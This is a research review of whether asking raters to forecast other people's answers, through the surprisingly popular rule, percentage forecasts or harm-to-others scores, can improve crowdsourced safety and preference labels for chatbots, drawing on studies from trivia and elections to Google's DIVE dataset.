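Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with two possible answers. Three groups (51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 other members of MIT) each judged 50 statements of the form "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania". Each statement named the state's most populous city. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 39 workers answered 80 true-or-false trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged photographs of skin lesions, 80 in all, as benign or malignant, and biopsies supplied the correct answers. Twenty MIT graduate students and 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, estimated whether each of 90 artworks would sell for more than $30,000.

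Over all 490 items, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. In other words, for every 100 items that the majority got wrong, the rule got about 79 wrong. On the items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8 percent fewer errors than the majority and 24.2 percent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2 percent fewer than a method that picks the answer with the most confident supporters, but that difference could be due to chance. (The paper counts 290 items with confidence ratings, although the three studies that asked for confidence had only 210 between them.)

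The gain varied by subject. Errors fell by 48 percent on state capitals but by only 14 percent on trivia. On 81 percent of the trivia questions, the average forecast was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 22 percent of items in the other studies. When the average forecast is close to 50 percent, the rule nearly always agrees with the majority.

The artworks show how a majority can be wrong even when its members reason sensibly. People know that most artworks are cheap, so they guess low when they don't recognise one. A vote then counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of calling it expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. The rule cut the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50 percent to about 25 percent. Safety raters could have the same problem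 if they know that most chatbot replies are harmless and therefore rate a reply as harmless when they are unsure.

Many of these questions were likely to mislead people, though. The most populous city is a tempting wrong answer for many states, and the researchers used pilot surveys to choose trivia questions that the majority got wrong about half the time. Raters who apply a clear safety policy are probably wrong much less often. The rule would then have fewer wrong majorities to correct and more correct ones that it might overturn.

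A company that wanted to check whether the rule beats the majority would need many items with known answers. Prelec and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies in which 30 ideal respondents answered 50 questions each. The majority was right 86 percent of the time and the rule was right more often, but its advantage was statistically significant in only 392 of the studies.

### Weaker results on sports and elections

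The rule has done less well at predicting events. In 2018, Lee, Danileiko and Vi tested it on all 256 regular-season games of an American football season, using Mechanical Turk workers who rated themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about the sport. They first reported that it predicted 174 winners, slightly more than a majority vote of the same workers. After finding a coding error, they published *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"*, in which the rule got 170 games right, slightly fewer than the majority vote.

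In the corrected results, the rule was right in 41 games that the majority got wrong or tied, and wrong in 39 that the majority got right. In one game, 22 percent of the workers picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, while the workers had predicted, on average, that 20 percent would. The rule therefore picked the Browns, but the Steelers won. Between 12 and 33 workers qualified as extremely knowledgeable each week, so a single vote counted for more than this two-point gap.

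In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three further studies and tested people's knowledge with quizzes. Students predicted football games, Mechanical Turk workers predicted races in the 2018 US midterm elections, and a group drawn mostly from online basketball and betting forums predicted basketball games. The table gives the percentage of events that each method predicted correctly.

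| Events | Participants | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 |
| | High scorers on the quiz | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| 110 election races | All workers | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| | Self-rated experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| | High scorers on the quiz | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| 465 basketball games | Whole group | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |

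Among people with proven knowledge, the rule did best of the three methods, but it beat the majority by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games, with ties counting as half. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The election quiz was also too easy to distinguish real experts from other workers, since 116 of the 309 workers got every question right. Among self-described experts, the rule got six more races wrong than the majority did.

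Choosing better raters can improve accuracy more than choosing a better rule. In the football study, restricting the vote to high scorers raised the majority's accuracy by 5.1 points, and the surprisingly popular rule added another 1.2. In the election study, the rule helped more, adding 3.2 points compared with 0.5 from restricting the vote to high scorers.

### When there is no informed minority

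Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that some evidence is widely known while other evidence is "concentrated in small groups". The rule works by detecting evidence of the second kind. Before a football game, nobody knows the result and most fans have seen the same statistics, so there may be no small group with extra evidence. If there isn't, a gap between the votes and people's forecasts of those votes shows only that people misjudged how others would vote.

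Safety raters could misjudge one another in the same way. Suppose the 30 raters who object to the medical reply distrust all medical advice from machines, and the other 70 underestimate how common that distrust is. The votes and forecasts could be the same as if the 30 had recognised a dangerous dose, so the rule would label the reply unsafe either way. If the company applied the rule to a batch of medical replies, the rule might label all of them unsafe, including the accurate ones.

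The rule can also mislabel obvious items. If three of 100 raters click "unsafe" by accident on a harmless recipe, and the average forecast is 2 percent, the rule labels the recipe unsafe. A company could require a minimum gap between votes and forecasts, but the theorem assumes an infinite pool of raters, so it doesn't show how large the gap should be. McCoy and Prelec's statistical version of the rule would help because it allows for errors in forecasts and calculates a probability for each answer, which would show that the recipe was a close call.

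Results from a related method also suggest that forecasts help most on hard questions. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020), 459 people judged true-or-false science statements from a set of 500, drawn from US school material at five levels of difficulty. They estimated the probability that each statement was true and forecast the average estimate. The researchers gave more weight to people whose estimate was further from their forecast of the average, on the theory that such people have information that others lack. They also pushed the weighted average toward 0 or 100 percent to correct for excessive caution. The result scored 6.6 points higher than a simple average on a 100-point accuracy scale. Its advantage over the other methods came from the harder questions. The researchers had expected little or no benefit on the easiest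 ones, because most people already know the answers.

This is a reason to use the rule only on items that raters disagree about. Even then, it can help only if some raters know something relevant that the others don't.

### Extending the rule to rankings

Some preference data come from raters who rank several replies instead of choosing between two. Four replies have 24 possible orders and five have 120, too many for a rater to sensibly forecast a percentage for each. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) asked for simpler forecasts in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* They showed 720 Mechanical Turk workers sets of four countries, films or paintings. Some workers picked the top item in each set, such as the most populous country, and others ranked all four. Most also forecast either the most common top choice or a ranking based on other people's answers.

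The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and applied the prediction-normalised vote to each pair. The vote requires percentages, so they converted the ranked forecasts into percentages using two parameters, which they tuned on 15 questions with known answers and then tested on other questions. A company with no correct answers for its own items would have to get these parameters elsewhere.

Individual votes and individual forecasts of other people's votes were each about as accurate as random guesses, but combining the two gave much better results. When workers ranked all four items and forecast a full ranking, the rule also beat every standard voting method that the researchers tried. Workers took longer to make more detailed forecasts but did not rate the task as noticeably harder. Having workers pick one item and forecast a ranking worked better than having them rank the items and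 forecast one top choice, so a company with time for only one detailed question may do better to ask for a detailed forecast than a detailed vote.

In *SP-Rank* (January 2026), Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan released a larger dataset of 12,384 responses from 1,152 participants. They describe each response as a vote paired with a forecast, but two of the nine question formats ask for no forecast. Not all of this evidence is new. The 720 participants who judged sets of four items match those in the 2021 experiment in number, tasks and pay. The other 432 judged sets of five.

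To test the rule, the researchers tried to reconstruct a full ranking of 50 or 36 items from answers about these small sets. They combined the sets in several ways, including the Copeland method, which ranks items by how many head-to-head comparisons they win, and the Maximin method, which ranks them by their worst head-to-head result. They then compared the results with the correct ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table shows some of these correlations.

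| Set size | Participants' vote | Participants' forecast | Copeland, votes only | Copeland, with forecasts | Maximin, votes only | Maximin, with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Top item | Top item | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Full ranking | Full ranking | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Top item | Top item | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 5 | Top two, unordered | Top two, unordered | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
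| 5 | Full ranking | Full ranking | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 5 | Top three, unordered | Full ranking | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.92 |

Most of the gains are large. *SP-Rank* describes them as consistent across all formats, but when participants named only a top item and forecast only the most common choice, using the forecasts slightly lowered the correlation under Maximin. That format gained the least from forecasts, and it is the closest to ordinary preference data, where a rater picks the best reply. Asking for an unordered top two, with a forecast of the same kind, worked far better and is still fairly easy for raters.

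All the questions have correct answers, since they are about national populations, lifetime box-office earnings and auction prices. *SP-Rank* calls paintings the most subjective of the three subjects, but participants ranked them by price, not by how much they liked them. The votes were also unusually poor, with correlations close to zero under Copeland, which left much room for improvement. The researchers suggest that the data could train reward models for chatbots, but did not train any.

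### Has anyone tried it on safety labels or preference data?

Searches for work on toxicity labels, hate speech, content moderation, misinformation and chatbot preference data found no study that applied the rule to people's safety or preference labels and measured whether it improved them. Existing tests of the rule cover quizzes, diagnoses, prices, sports and elections.

The surprisingly popular rule might also work for some safety labels. Whether a reply recommends a dangerous dose is a factual question, and a few raters with medical training might know the answer and also know that most people don't. Whether a joke is offensive may have no correct answer, and using the rule to identify harms that only a few raters feel requires a different justification.

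Preference data are even harder to fit to the theory. Lambert notes that the reply a rater chooses is often not correct in any general sense. Suppose two replies differ only in tone, 70 percent of raters prefer reply A, and raters predicted on average that 80 percent would. The surprisingly popular rule picks B. A developer who trained on that label would push the chatbot toward the tone that most raters liked less, just because raters had overestimated A's popularity. Conitzer and colleagues noted that standard reward models also assume one true set of scores. But when raters simply have different tastes, these models still give the more popular reply the higher score.

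The nearest work on moderation, *Venire* (2024), uses forecasts for another purpose. It describes a system that sends some of an online community's moderation cases to a panel instead of a single moderator. In one test, raters predicted whether other people would disagree about whether a comment broke a community rule. Their predictions were right about 62 percent of the time when checked against the decisions of six other raters, roughly the same as a machine-learning model's. The surprisingly popular rule can tolerate inaccurate forecasts only if they err in the direction the theory expects, which *Venire* did not test.

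A direct test would need safety items whose correct answers don't come from a vote, such as medical replies that clinicians have checked against the evidence. Raters would label each reply and forecast the percentage of "unsafe" labels, and researchers would count how many of the majorities overturned by the rule were wrong. Google's *Whose View of Safety?* data can't be used for this test because its raters did not forecast how many people would object.

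## Do forecasts describe the pool more cheaply than raters' own labels?

The surprisingly popular rule uses the gap between votes and forecasts. A company that only wants to know what share of its pool would call a reply unsafe can instead use the average forecast as an estimate of that share. This makes sense only if forecasts cost less than enough ordinary votes to measure the share. Chung and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces tests this most directly.

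### Forty faces and eight ways of asking

The researchers took the 40 most ambiguous photographs from a collection of 2,052 and asked 1,960 Mechanical Turk workers to rate the emotion in them on a five-step scale from negative to positive. Some workers gave their own view and others made a forecast in each of four answer formats (one label, several ticked labels, a ranking or 100 tokens), making eight conditions. Each worker judged five faces in one condition for a flat $1.20, so nobody earned more for an accurate forecast. A separate group of 500 workers supplied the ordinary labels used as the reference distribution.

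Asking raters to tick every label they thought others were likely to choose worked best. The average of six of these forecasts came closer to the reference than ten ordinary single labels did. A forecast took roughly 1.3 times as long as a single label, so using 40 percent fewer workers reduced working time by only 21.4 percent.

Much of this saving seems to come from ticking several labels, whoever's view they represent. Eight workers who ticked every label they found plausible themselves also beat ten single labels, in 3.2 percent less time. When the researchers gave every condition the time that four single labels take, both ticking formats beat single labels, and forecasting had no significant advantage over giving one's own view. Among individual answers, forecasting improved accuracy only in the ticking format. Its overall effect was still detectable when the researchers combined two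 answers but disappeared with three or more. Chung and colleagues still advise asking workers about other workers, but the case for doing so is weaker than the case for letting them tick several labels.

### Why percentages did worse

Dividing 100 tokens lets a worker describe the exact split of opinion, so the researchers expected it to be the most accurate format. Workers who used tokens picked out the right labels about as often as those who ticked or ranked them. They also put the labels in order about as well as workers who ranked them, but they made mistakes in how many tokens they gave each label.

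The researchers measured these mistakes with the Gini coefficient, which shows how unevenly the tokens are spread. It is 0 if all five labels get equal shares and 0.8 if one label gets everything. The workers' answers averaged 0.62, which is close to splitting the tokens evenly between two labels. This average barely changed between clear and ambiguous faces. When the reference distribution's Gini coefficient was higher by 0.1, that of the workers' answers was higher by only about 0.01.

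When a worker ticks three labels, each automatically gets a third of the weight, so the format stops people from putting nearly all of it on a favourite. Chung and colleagues suggest that people notice one interpretation first and then give it too much weight. They could not check this because they had not recorded the order in which workers chose labels.

The winning format has little to offer for a yes-or-no safety label. A rater can tick "safe", "unsafe" or both, so the only possible forecasts are 0, 100 and 50 percent. It would suit a graded scale better, such as the 0-to-4 harm scale in Google's *Whose View of Safety?* project. But Chung and colleagues limit their findings to items where people disagree mainly because the item is ambiguous. They expect people to be worse at imagining others' answers when they have strong personal views, such as on political speeches. Jokes about religion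 probably provoke strong personal views too, so the findings may not apply to them.

### Noise, bias and the number of raters

For a yes-or-no label, raters have to forecast a percentage, and whether this beats voting depends on how many raters the company can afford. Suppose 30 percent of the pool would call a reply unsafe, and the company asks n raters picked at random. If they vote, the share who vote unsafe is right on average but varies with who is picked, with an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 / n, or 0.21/n.

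If the same raters forecast the share instead, their answers contain two kinds of error. One varies from rater to rater and shrinks as the company averages more forecasts. If its standard deviation is 0.2, it adds 0.04/n to the squared error. The other is the bias that would remain even if the whole pool made forecasts. If that bias is 0.08, it adds 0.0064 however many raters there are. The two methods are equally accurate when

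0.21/n = 0.04/n + 0.0064

which gives n = 26.6. The table shows the typical error, the square root of the expected squared error, in percentage points.

| Raters | Own votes | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 10.2 |
| 27 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 8.2 |

With these invented but plausible numbers, forecasts are clearly better than raters' own labels when there are five or ten raters, and worse when there are 27 or more. The Google project collected roughly 32 judgments per image, which would be too many for forecasts to help.

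The break-even point is very sensitive to the bias, because the formula squares it. A bias of 4 points instead of 8 would raise the break-even point to about 106 raters. In the medical example, where 30 percent object and the average forecast is 15, the bias is 15 points, so forecasts would do better only with seven raters or fewer. The extra time forecasts take matters less. If a forecast took twice as long as a vote, forecasts would still do better on any budget that covered 20 votes or fewer.

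Forecasts also lose their advantage on items that nearly everyone judges the same way. If only 3 percent of the pool would object, the squared error of the vote is about 0.029/n, below the 0.04/n from noise in the forecasts. Raters' forecasts would probably vary less for such an item, but the company would gain little by asking for them.

Existing safety datasets often have so few labels per item that forecasts are worth considering. Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, examined 100,000 Wikipedia comments that each had ten toxicity labels. They considered ten too few to represent the different combinations of age, gender and education. Only 30 of the roughly 3,500 workers were over 60, while 1,862 were between 18 and 30. Balayn and Bozzon suggested studying the work of Chung and colleagues for this problem, but did not test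 it on the comments.

A company could try to remove the bias by collecting 100 votes on each of a few dozen items, measuring how far off the forecasts are, and adjusting all its other forecasts by that amount. This would work only if the bias were similar from item to item, and the psychology of forecasting suggests that it isn't.

### People expect others to agree with them

The Bayesian truth serum relies on people seeing their own view as more common than others see it. Ross, Greene and House (1977) named this tendency in *The "False Consensus Effect"* and showed it in several experiments. In the best known, they asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. For 40 of the students, the board read "Repent". The 20 who agreed to wear it estimated, on average, that 63.5 percent of students would agree, while the 20 who refused estimated 23.3 percent.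 Each group thought it was in the majority. The average of all 40 estimates was about 43 percent, seven points below the actual 50 percent.

False consensus biases the average forecast whenever the errors on the two sides don't cancel. Suppose 30 percent of raters object to a reply and overestimate the share who object by 20 points, while the other 70 percent underestimate it by 20 points. The first group forecasts 50 percent and the second forecasts 10, so the average is 22 percent, which is 8 points too low, the same bias as in the calculation above. The average leans toward the majority because the majority makes more of the forecasts. If 70 percent of raters objected instead, the same errors would make the average 8 points too high, so subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would not help.

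Sometimes the errors nearly cancel. *You know what's on our shopping list* (Nelson, 2014) describes a survey of 397 people about 18 supermarket products. On their last shopping trip, 42 percent had bought laundry detergent. Buyers guessed that 69 percent had, and non-buyers guessed 29 percent, but the weighted average of their guesses is about 46 percent. Across all 18 products, the average guesses had a correlation of 0.95 with the true figures. That is a strong correlation, but it would be the same if every guess were ten points lower. A company could tolerate such an error if it only wanted to find its most disputed items, but not if it needed the actual percentages.

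Bias can also come from sources other than projection. For the other 40 students, the sandwich board read "Eat at Joe's", and 70 percent agreed to wear it. Those who agreed estimated that 61 percent would agree, and those who refused estimated 43 percent, so both groups guessed too low. Ross and colleagues accept that a majority and a minority can misjudge a behaviour in the same direction.

### Is it a mistake to project one's own view?

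The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1999) argued that it is often reasonable for people to treat their own answer as evidence of how others would answer, because a single observation is evidence of how common something is, even when it is about oneself. Suppose someone knows only their own answer to a yes-or-no question and had considered every possible share of "yes" answers equally likely. By Bayes' rule, they should estimate that two thirds of people would say yes if they would say yes themselves, and one third if they would say no. The students' estimates, averaged across the two sandwich boards, were 62 and 33 percent.

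On this argument, people should give their own answers less weight as they learn how others answered. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) tested this with students at Brown University. In one experiment, 97 students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". They then saw an answer that supposedly came from a randomly chosen earlier participant, and estimated how many people would agree. The two answers were equally good evidence, but a student's own answer shifted the estimate by 21 points and the other person's by less than 10. In another experiment, students' own answers still influenced their estimates even after they had seen 20 other people give the same answer.

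Warnings and feedback did not eliminate this bias. In a third experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test and estimated how many people would agree with each. Some read an explanation of the bias and a request to avoid it, some saw the true figure after each estimate, some got both and some got neither. For every statement, students who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed. The average gap was 12.7 points with neither kind of help and 9.1 points with both, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the true figures did reduce the typical error from about 22 points to 19, mainly because students made less extreme estimates. Chung and colleagues similarly suggest showing labelling workers example items with the real distribution of answers.

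Telling raters to ignore their own opinion could even make forecasts worse. The students' estimates were only weakly correlated with the truth, at 0.07. When Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation fell to 0.01. Projection was excessive, but it was also the source of nearly all the accuracy they had. (It may work differently in forecasts for named groups, since earlier research by Krueger found no excess projection onto groups that people don't belong to.)

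### Lessons from elections

Elections offer a larger test because the true result becomes known. Most polls ask people how they will vote, but some also ask who they think will win. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compared the two questions using a long-running academic survey that asked the same people both. The data covered 345 state contests in US presidential elections between 1952 and 2008, with an average of only 38 respondents per state.

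The majority's voting intentions matched the winner in 69.3 percent of the contests, and the majority's expectations in 80.9 percent. When the two differed, the expectations were right more than three quarters of the time. People changing their minds before voting doesn't explain the gap, because the votes they reported in a survey after the elections matched the winner in only 70.4 percent of contests. Samples of 38 people were often too small to reflect the state, and expectations made up for this by drawing on what respondents knew about others. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that people answered as if they had polled 20 friends, although another version of their paper puts the number at ten.

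This fits the calculation above, in which forecasts do best with few respondents. But voters talk about politics with friends and see polls in the news, while safety raters rarely learn how anyone else judged a chatbot's reply. Naming a winner is also easier than estimating a share, since someone who wrongly expects a landslide in a close race can still name the right winner.

*Asking voters who they think will win* (Graefe, 2014) found that expectation polls were more accurate on average than four established forecasting methods in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2012. But these polls can fail when most people share an error. Before the 2016 election, *Using citizen forecasts we predict* (Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck) used people's expectations to forecast that Hillary Clinton would win with 362 electoral votes. Donald Trump won, and asking more people the same question would not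 have corrected the forecast.

Rothschild and Wolfers also report that expectations can produce accurate forecasts from extremely skewed samples. That would help with safety labelling, where raters seldom resemble a chatbot's users. In the example of the 8-point bias, suppose only 10 percent of the hired raters object, compared with 30 percent of the pool. Their forecasts would average 14 percent, which is closer to the pool's figure than their votes are but still 16 points too low.

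The benefit shrinks further when each side is sure that it is the majority. Bright Line Watch's *America confronts the state of its politics in 2024* (2024) reported that in autumn 2024, 87 percent of Republicans and 90 percent of Democrats expected their own candidate to win. If the rest expected the other candidate to win, about 59 percent of a sample with 60 percent Democrats and 40 percent Republicans would have named the Democrat. Asking about expectations would therefore have corrected almost none of the skew.

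### Other ways to learn more from each rater

A company can also ask raters how sure they are of their own answers. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, recruited 248 people to label 1,000 small, often blurry pictures of subjects such as frogs and trucks. Each person gave the most likely label and its probability, could add a second label and probability, and marked any labels that were definitely wrong. The instructions also asked them to consider how 100 other workers might respond, so the answers were partly forecasts.

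Image classifiers trained on these detailed answers from about six people per picture performed about as well as classifiers trained on ordinary labels from about 51 people. But each answer took 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for an ordinary label, so the method took about twice as much rater time per picture (192 seconds compared with about 92).

When Collins and colleagues kept only each person's top two labels and weighted them equally, the classifiers' probabilities were only slightly less accurate. They estimate that collecting labels this quicker way would take about 77 seconds per picture. As in the experiment with faces, most of the benefit came from letting people name more than one label, and exact percentages added little.

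Asking raters how sure they are measures doubt, which is different from disagreement. If a picture is blurry, each person's doubt roughly predicts how a crowd would split. But half the raters may be certain that a joke is harmful and the other half certain that it's harmless. Each would then put the chance of harm at 0 or 100 percent, and a small group's answers would reveal no more about the pool than ordinary votes would. A forecast could still be useful, because a rater can be sure of their own view and know that others disagree.

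Statistical pooling requires no extra work from the raters. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowd workers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They trained a small neural network to predict the distribution of answers in a separate group of 19 workers from the answers of a few. They compared this with a standard method that moves the observed shares toward the average for all questions.

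On a five-point version of the scale, the network needed about 44 percent fewer workers to be equally accurate, or roughly ten instead of 18. It needed 54 percent fewer on the full 11-point scale, and 17 instead of 18 on a yes-or-no version. The standard method estimates how many people would answer at or below each point on the scale, using only whether each worker's answer was above or below that point. The network can also use how far above or below it was, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't show, and can learn that a certain worker is usually harsher than the rest.

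This could help with preference data, because many projects ask raters how much better one reply is than another but record only which reply they preferred. Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that with five-point answers, their method would need about 29 percent fewer raters to predict such preferences. It also needs a set of items with extra ratings to train the network. In their example, a project with 10,000 items would collect 160,000 ratings instead of 200,000, or 20 percent fewer. This assumes that the same raters judge every item, which is rare in large projects. The researchers also did not train a chatbot on the results.

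A graded scale may therefore be a better first step than a forecast question for a company that collects yes-or-no safety labels from a handful of raters. The company could both pool ratings and let raters tick several labels, and raters would still report their own judgments.

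## What changes when raters are asked how harmful others would find an item?

It is easier for raters to judge how harmful others would find an item than to forecast a percentage. The most direct evidence on such judgments comes from Google's *Whose View of Safety?* project, whose DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) dataset contains two harm scores from each rater for each image.

### The two questions and who answered them

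Raters scored how harmful each image was from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("completely"), or chose "unsure", first for themselves and then for "any other people". The instructions, which Wang and colleagues reprint, told raters to draw on their "unique values" and personal experiences but did not explain who the "other people" were. A rater could therefore picture an average adult, a child, someone from the group in the image, or the most easily upset person they know.

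Both questions appeared on the same form beside the image, so after the first image raters knew the second question was coming. Because every rater answered both, DIVE can't show whether thinking about other people changed raters' own scores.

Rastogi and colleagues chose 450 images for possible bias, 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence. Within each topic, they preferred images that professional raters had disagreed about, or that the professionals had called safe and the contest entrant had called unsafe. The images were therefore not typical of what an image generator produces. The raters were unusual too, since all lived in the United States or Britain, had some education beyond school, and had told Prolific they were willing to see harmful content.

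Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025) lists 707 raters. The researchers excluded 70 for low-quality work, leaving 637. Their warning signs included repeatedly giving matching answers to the two harm questions and calling more than 35 images harmless, and using these two signs could have affected the results. Either can be a sign of careless rating, but a careful rater might also believe that other people would react as they do.

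### Higher scores for other people

Wang and colleagues found that 79 percent of the 637 raters gave a higher average score for harm to others than for harm to themselves. About 11 percent gave a lower average for others, and 10 percent gave the same average for both. Of all raters, 24 percent scored harm to others more than half a point higher, while only two people scored it more than half a point lower.

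The exclusions can't explain this pattern. The 79 percent is 503 people, so even if none of the 70 excluded raters had scored others higher, the figure would still have been 71 percent.

The table shows the average scores Rastogi and colleagues report for each group. The last column, calculated from the second, shows how harmful the other groups found the images for themselves. For Latinx raters, for example, it is the average of the scores that the other four ethnic groups gave for themselves.

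| Raters | Own harm | Harm to others | Gap | Own harm reported by the remaining groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 | 1.08 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 | 1.01 |

Across the whole pool, raters' own harm ratings averaged about 0.97, and their predictions of others' ratings averaged about 1.28. The three age groups hardly differed, averaging 0.96 or 0.97 for their own ratings and between 1.27 and 1.30 for their predictions.

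Wang and colleagues publish averages for the same groups, such as 0.77 and 1.13 for men, and nearly all are about 9 percent lower than those in the table. They probably counted the five harmless check pictures along with each rater's 50 real images, which would lower the averages by that much. If so, the gaps they report for individual raters are also slightly too small.

Groups differed less when raters scored harm to others than when they scored harm to themselves. If one woman and one man score an image's harm to themselves, the woman's score has a 55 percent chance of being higher, counting ties as half. That chance falls to 52 percent when they score harm to others. For a Black rater and a White rater, the chance that the Black rater's score is higher falls from 57 to 53 percent. A company that asked only about harm to others would therefore see smaller differences between groups and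 less of the harm that particular groups notice.

### Who raters had in mind

Raters could also leave comments, and did so for about 17 percent of their ratings. A third of the raters never commented, so the comments overrepresent those who had something to say.

Some raters thought of people with a particular history. One wrote that a picture could "trigger ptsd for people who witnessed or experienced the 911 attack", and another mentioned women who had been sexually harassed at work. Other raters named a nationality or ethnic group that might take offence.

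Many comments mentioned only "people" or "some people". One rater wrote of an image of a sleeping man covered in red paint, "Without the explanations people will think its blood stains." This rater had read the prompt, which mentioned paint, and realised that someone who saw only the picture would not know the red was paint. Asking about harm to others can bring out this kind of information even when the rater and the imagined viewer are equally sensitive.

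In an earlier paper on the same data, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) counted these phrases in women's comments. "People" made up 1.1 percent of the words in White women's comments and 0.7 percent for both Black and East Asian women. The researchers warn that White women's attention to "secondhand harm" may lead them to overestimate how harmful an image is. A word count can't test this because it shows only whom raters mentioned, not whether their judgments were right.

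Wang and colleagues also used a language model to look for moral language in the comments. Comments about protecting people from harm were associated with harm scores 0.79 points higher. However, when tested on Reddit posts that trained people had already labelled, the model found only 42 percent of those that expressed this concern.

### Do raters know something, or are they mistaken?

If raters know that some people are more vulnerable than they are, their scores for others should follow what those people report. Raters less sensitive than average should score an item as more harmful for others than for themselves, and more sensitive raters should do the reverse.

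Most raters can be right that others, on average, find an item more harmful than they do. Suppose 80 of 100 raters score an image 0 and the other 20 score it 4, so the average is 0.8. If everyone predicted that average, 80 raters would predict a score 0.8 points above their own and 20 would predict one 3.2 points below, so the average gap would be zero. The finding that 79 percent of raters predicted higher scores from others therefore doesn't prove that they were mistaken, but the pool's average gap of about 0.3 points is harder to explain.

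White raters and men correctly predicted that the rest of the pool would report more harm than they did, but they overestimated the difference. Black raters and women gave higher harm scores than the other groups in their categories. If they were predicting the average of those other groups, their predictions should have been lower than their own scores, but they were higher.

The comparison assumes that raters were thinking about people like those in the pool. They may instead have been thinking about the public, which includes children and people who would refuse paid work looking at harmful images. These people might well find the images worse than the pool did. Raters may also have taken "any other people" to mean the person who would mind most. If so, their scores for others were probably too low, because with about 32 raters per image and a lot of disagreement, the highest score raters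 gave for themselves would often be far above the average.

The larger gaps among men and White raters don't depend much on who is in the picture. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this explanation in which people predict higher harm ratings from others than they give themselves when a picture shows a group they don't belong to. Men would then have a larger gap than women mainly because of images that sexualise or stereotype women. Removing the 350 sexual and gender-related images only reduced the difference between men's and women's gaps from 0.155 to 0.140 points. Removing the 200 images about race and nationality also left the difference between White and non-White raters almost unchanged, at 0.071 points before and 0.074 after.

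The paper also describes one image whose prompt included the n-word. Every non-Black rater called the image unsafe, and every Black rater called it safe. This is only one image, but it shows that raters can be unanimous and still be wrong about the views of the group they presumably want to protect.

### The third-person effect

Communication researchers call the belief that other people are more affected by media than oneself the third-person effect, a term the sociologist W. Phillips Davison introduced in 1983. For example, someone might think that advertising works on everyone else but not on them. If the third-person effect explains the DIVE results, nearly every group should score others higher than themselves, including groups that are more sensitive than the rest, and the scores they give others should be higher than what those others report.

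The averages fit this prediction. All seven groups in the table expected others to find the items more harmful than they did themselves, and more harmful than the remaining groups actually did. This effect differs from false consensus, but both can happen at once, because a rater can start from their own reaction and then add a little for everyone else. That would produce the pattern among the ethnic groups, where Black and South Asian raters had the two highest averages both for their own harm scores and for their predictions of others' scores.

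### Reluctance to admit offence

A rater might be upset by a sexual image but find it easier to write that "some people" would be upset than to admit it. Survey and market researchers use this tendency in indirect questioning, where they ask what other people think or do about an embarrassing subject and treat the answer as a clue to the respondent's own view.

If this explains the gap, raters' scores for others are closer to their real reactions than their scores for themselves. The gap should then be widest for images that people find embarrassing to react to, and should shrink when raters are sure their answers are anonymous. Men's larger gap would fit if men are less willing to admit that an image disturbs them, but it would fit equally well if they know that women mind such images more.

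Reluctance may not explain much of the gap in DIVE. Raters worked online for researchers who knew them only by an ID number, and the instructions asked for their "genuine opinion". Social pressure can also work the other way. A rater who feels nothing at a racist picture may claim to be offended to look decent, which would make their own score too high.

The third-person effect and reluctance produce the same gap but have opposite consequences for a company choosing a label, because the third-person effect makes the score for others too high, while reluctance makes the rater's own score too low. Comparing the scores for others with what other raters reported can't distinguish the two explanations, because reluctant raters would have underreported too, making accurate predictions of their feelings look exaggerated. An experiment could give some raters much stronger privacy than others. If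 raters' own scores rose with privacy while their scores for others stayed the same, reluctance would be the better explanation.

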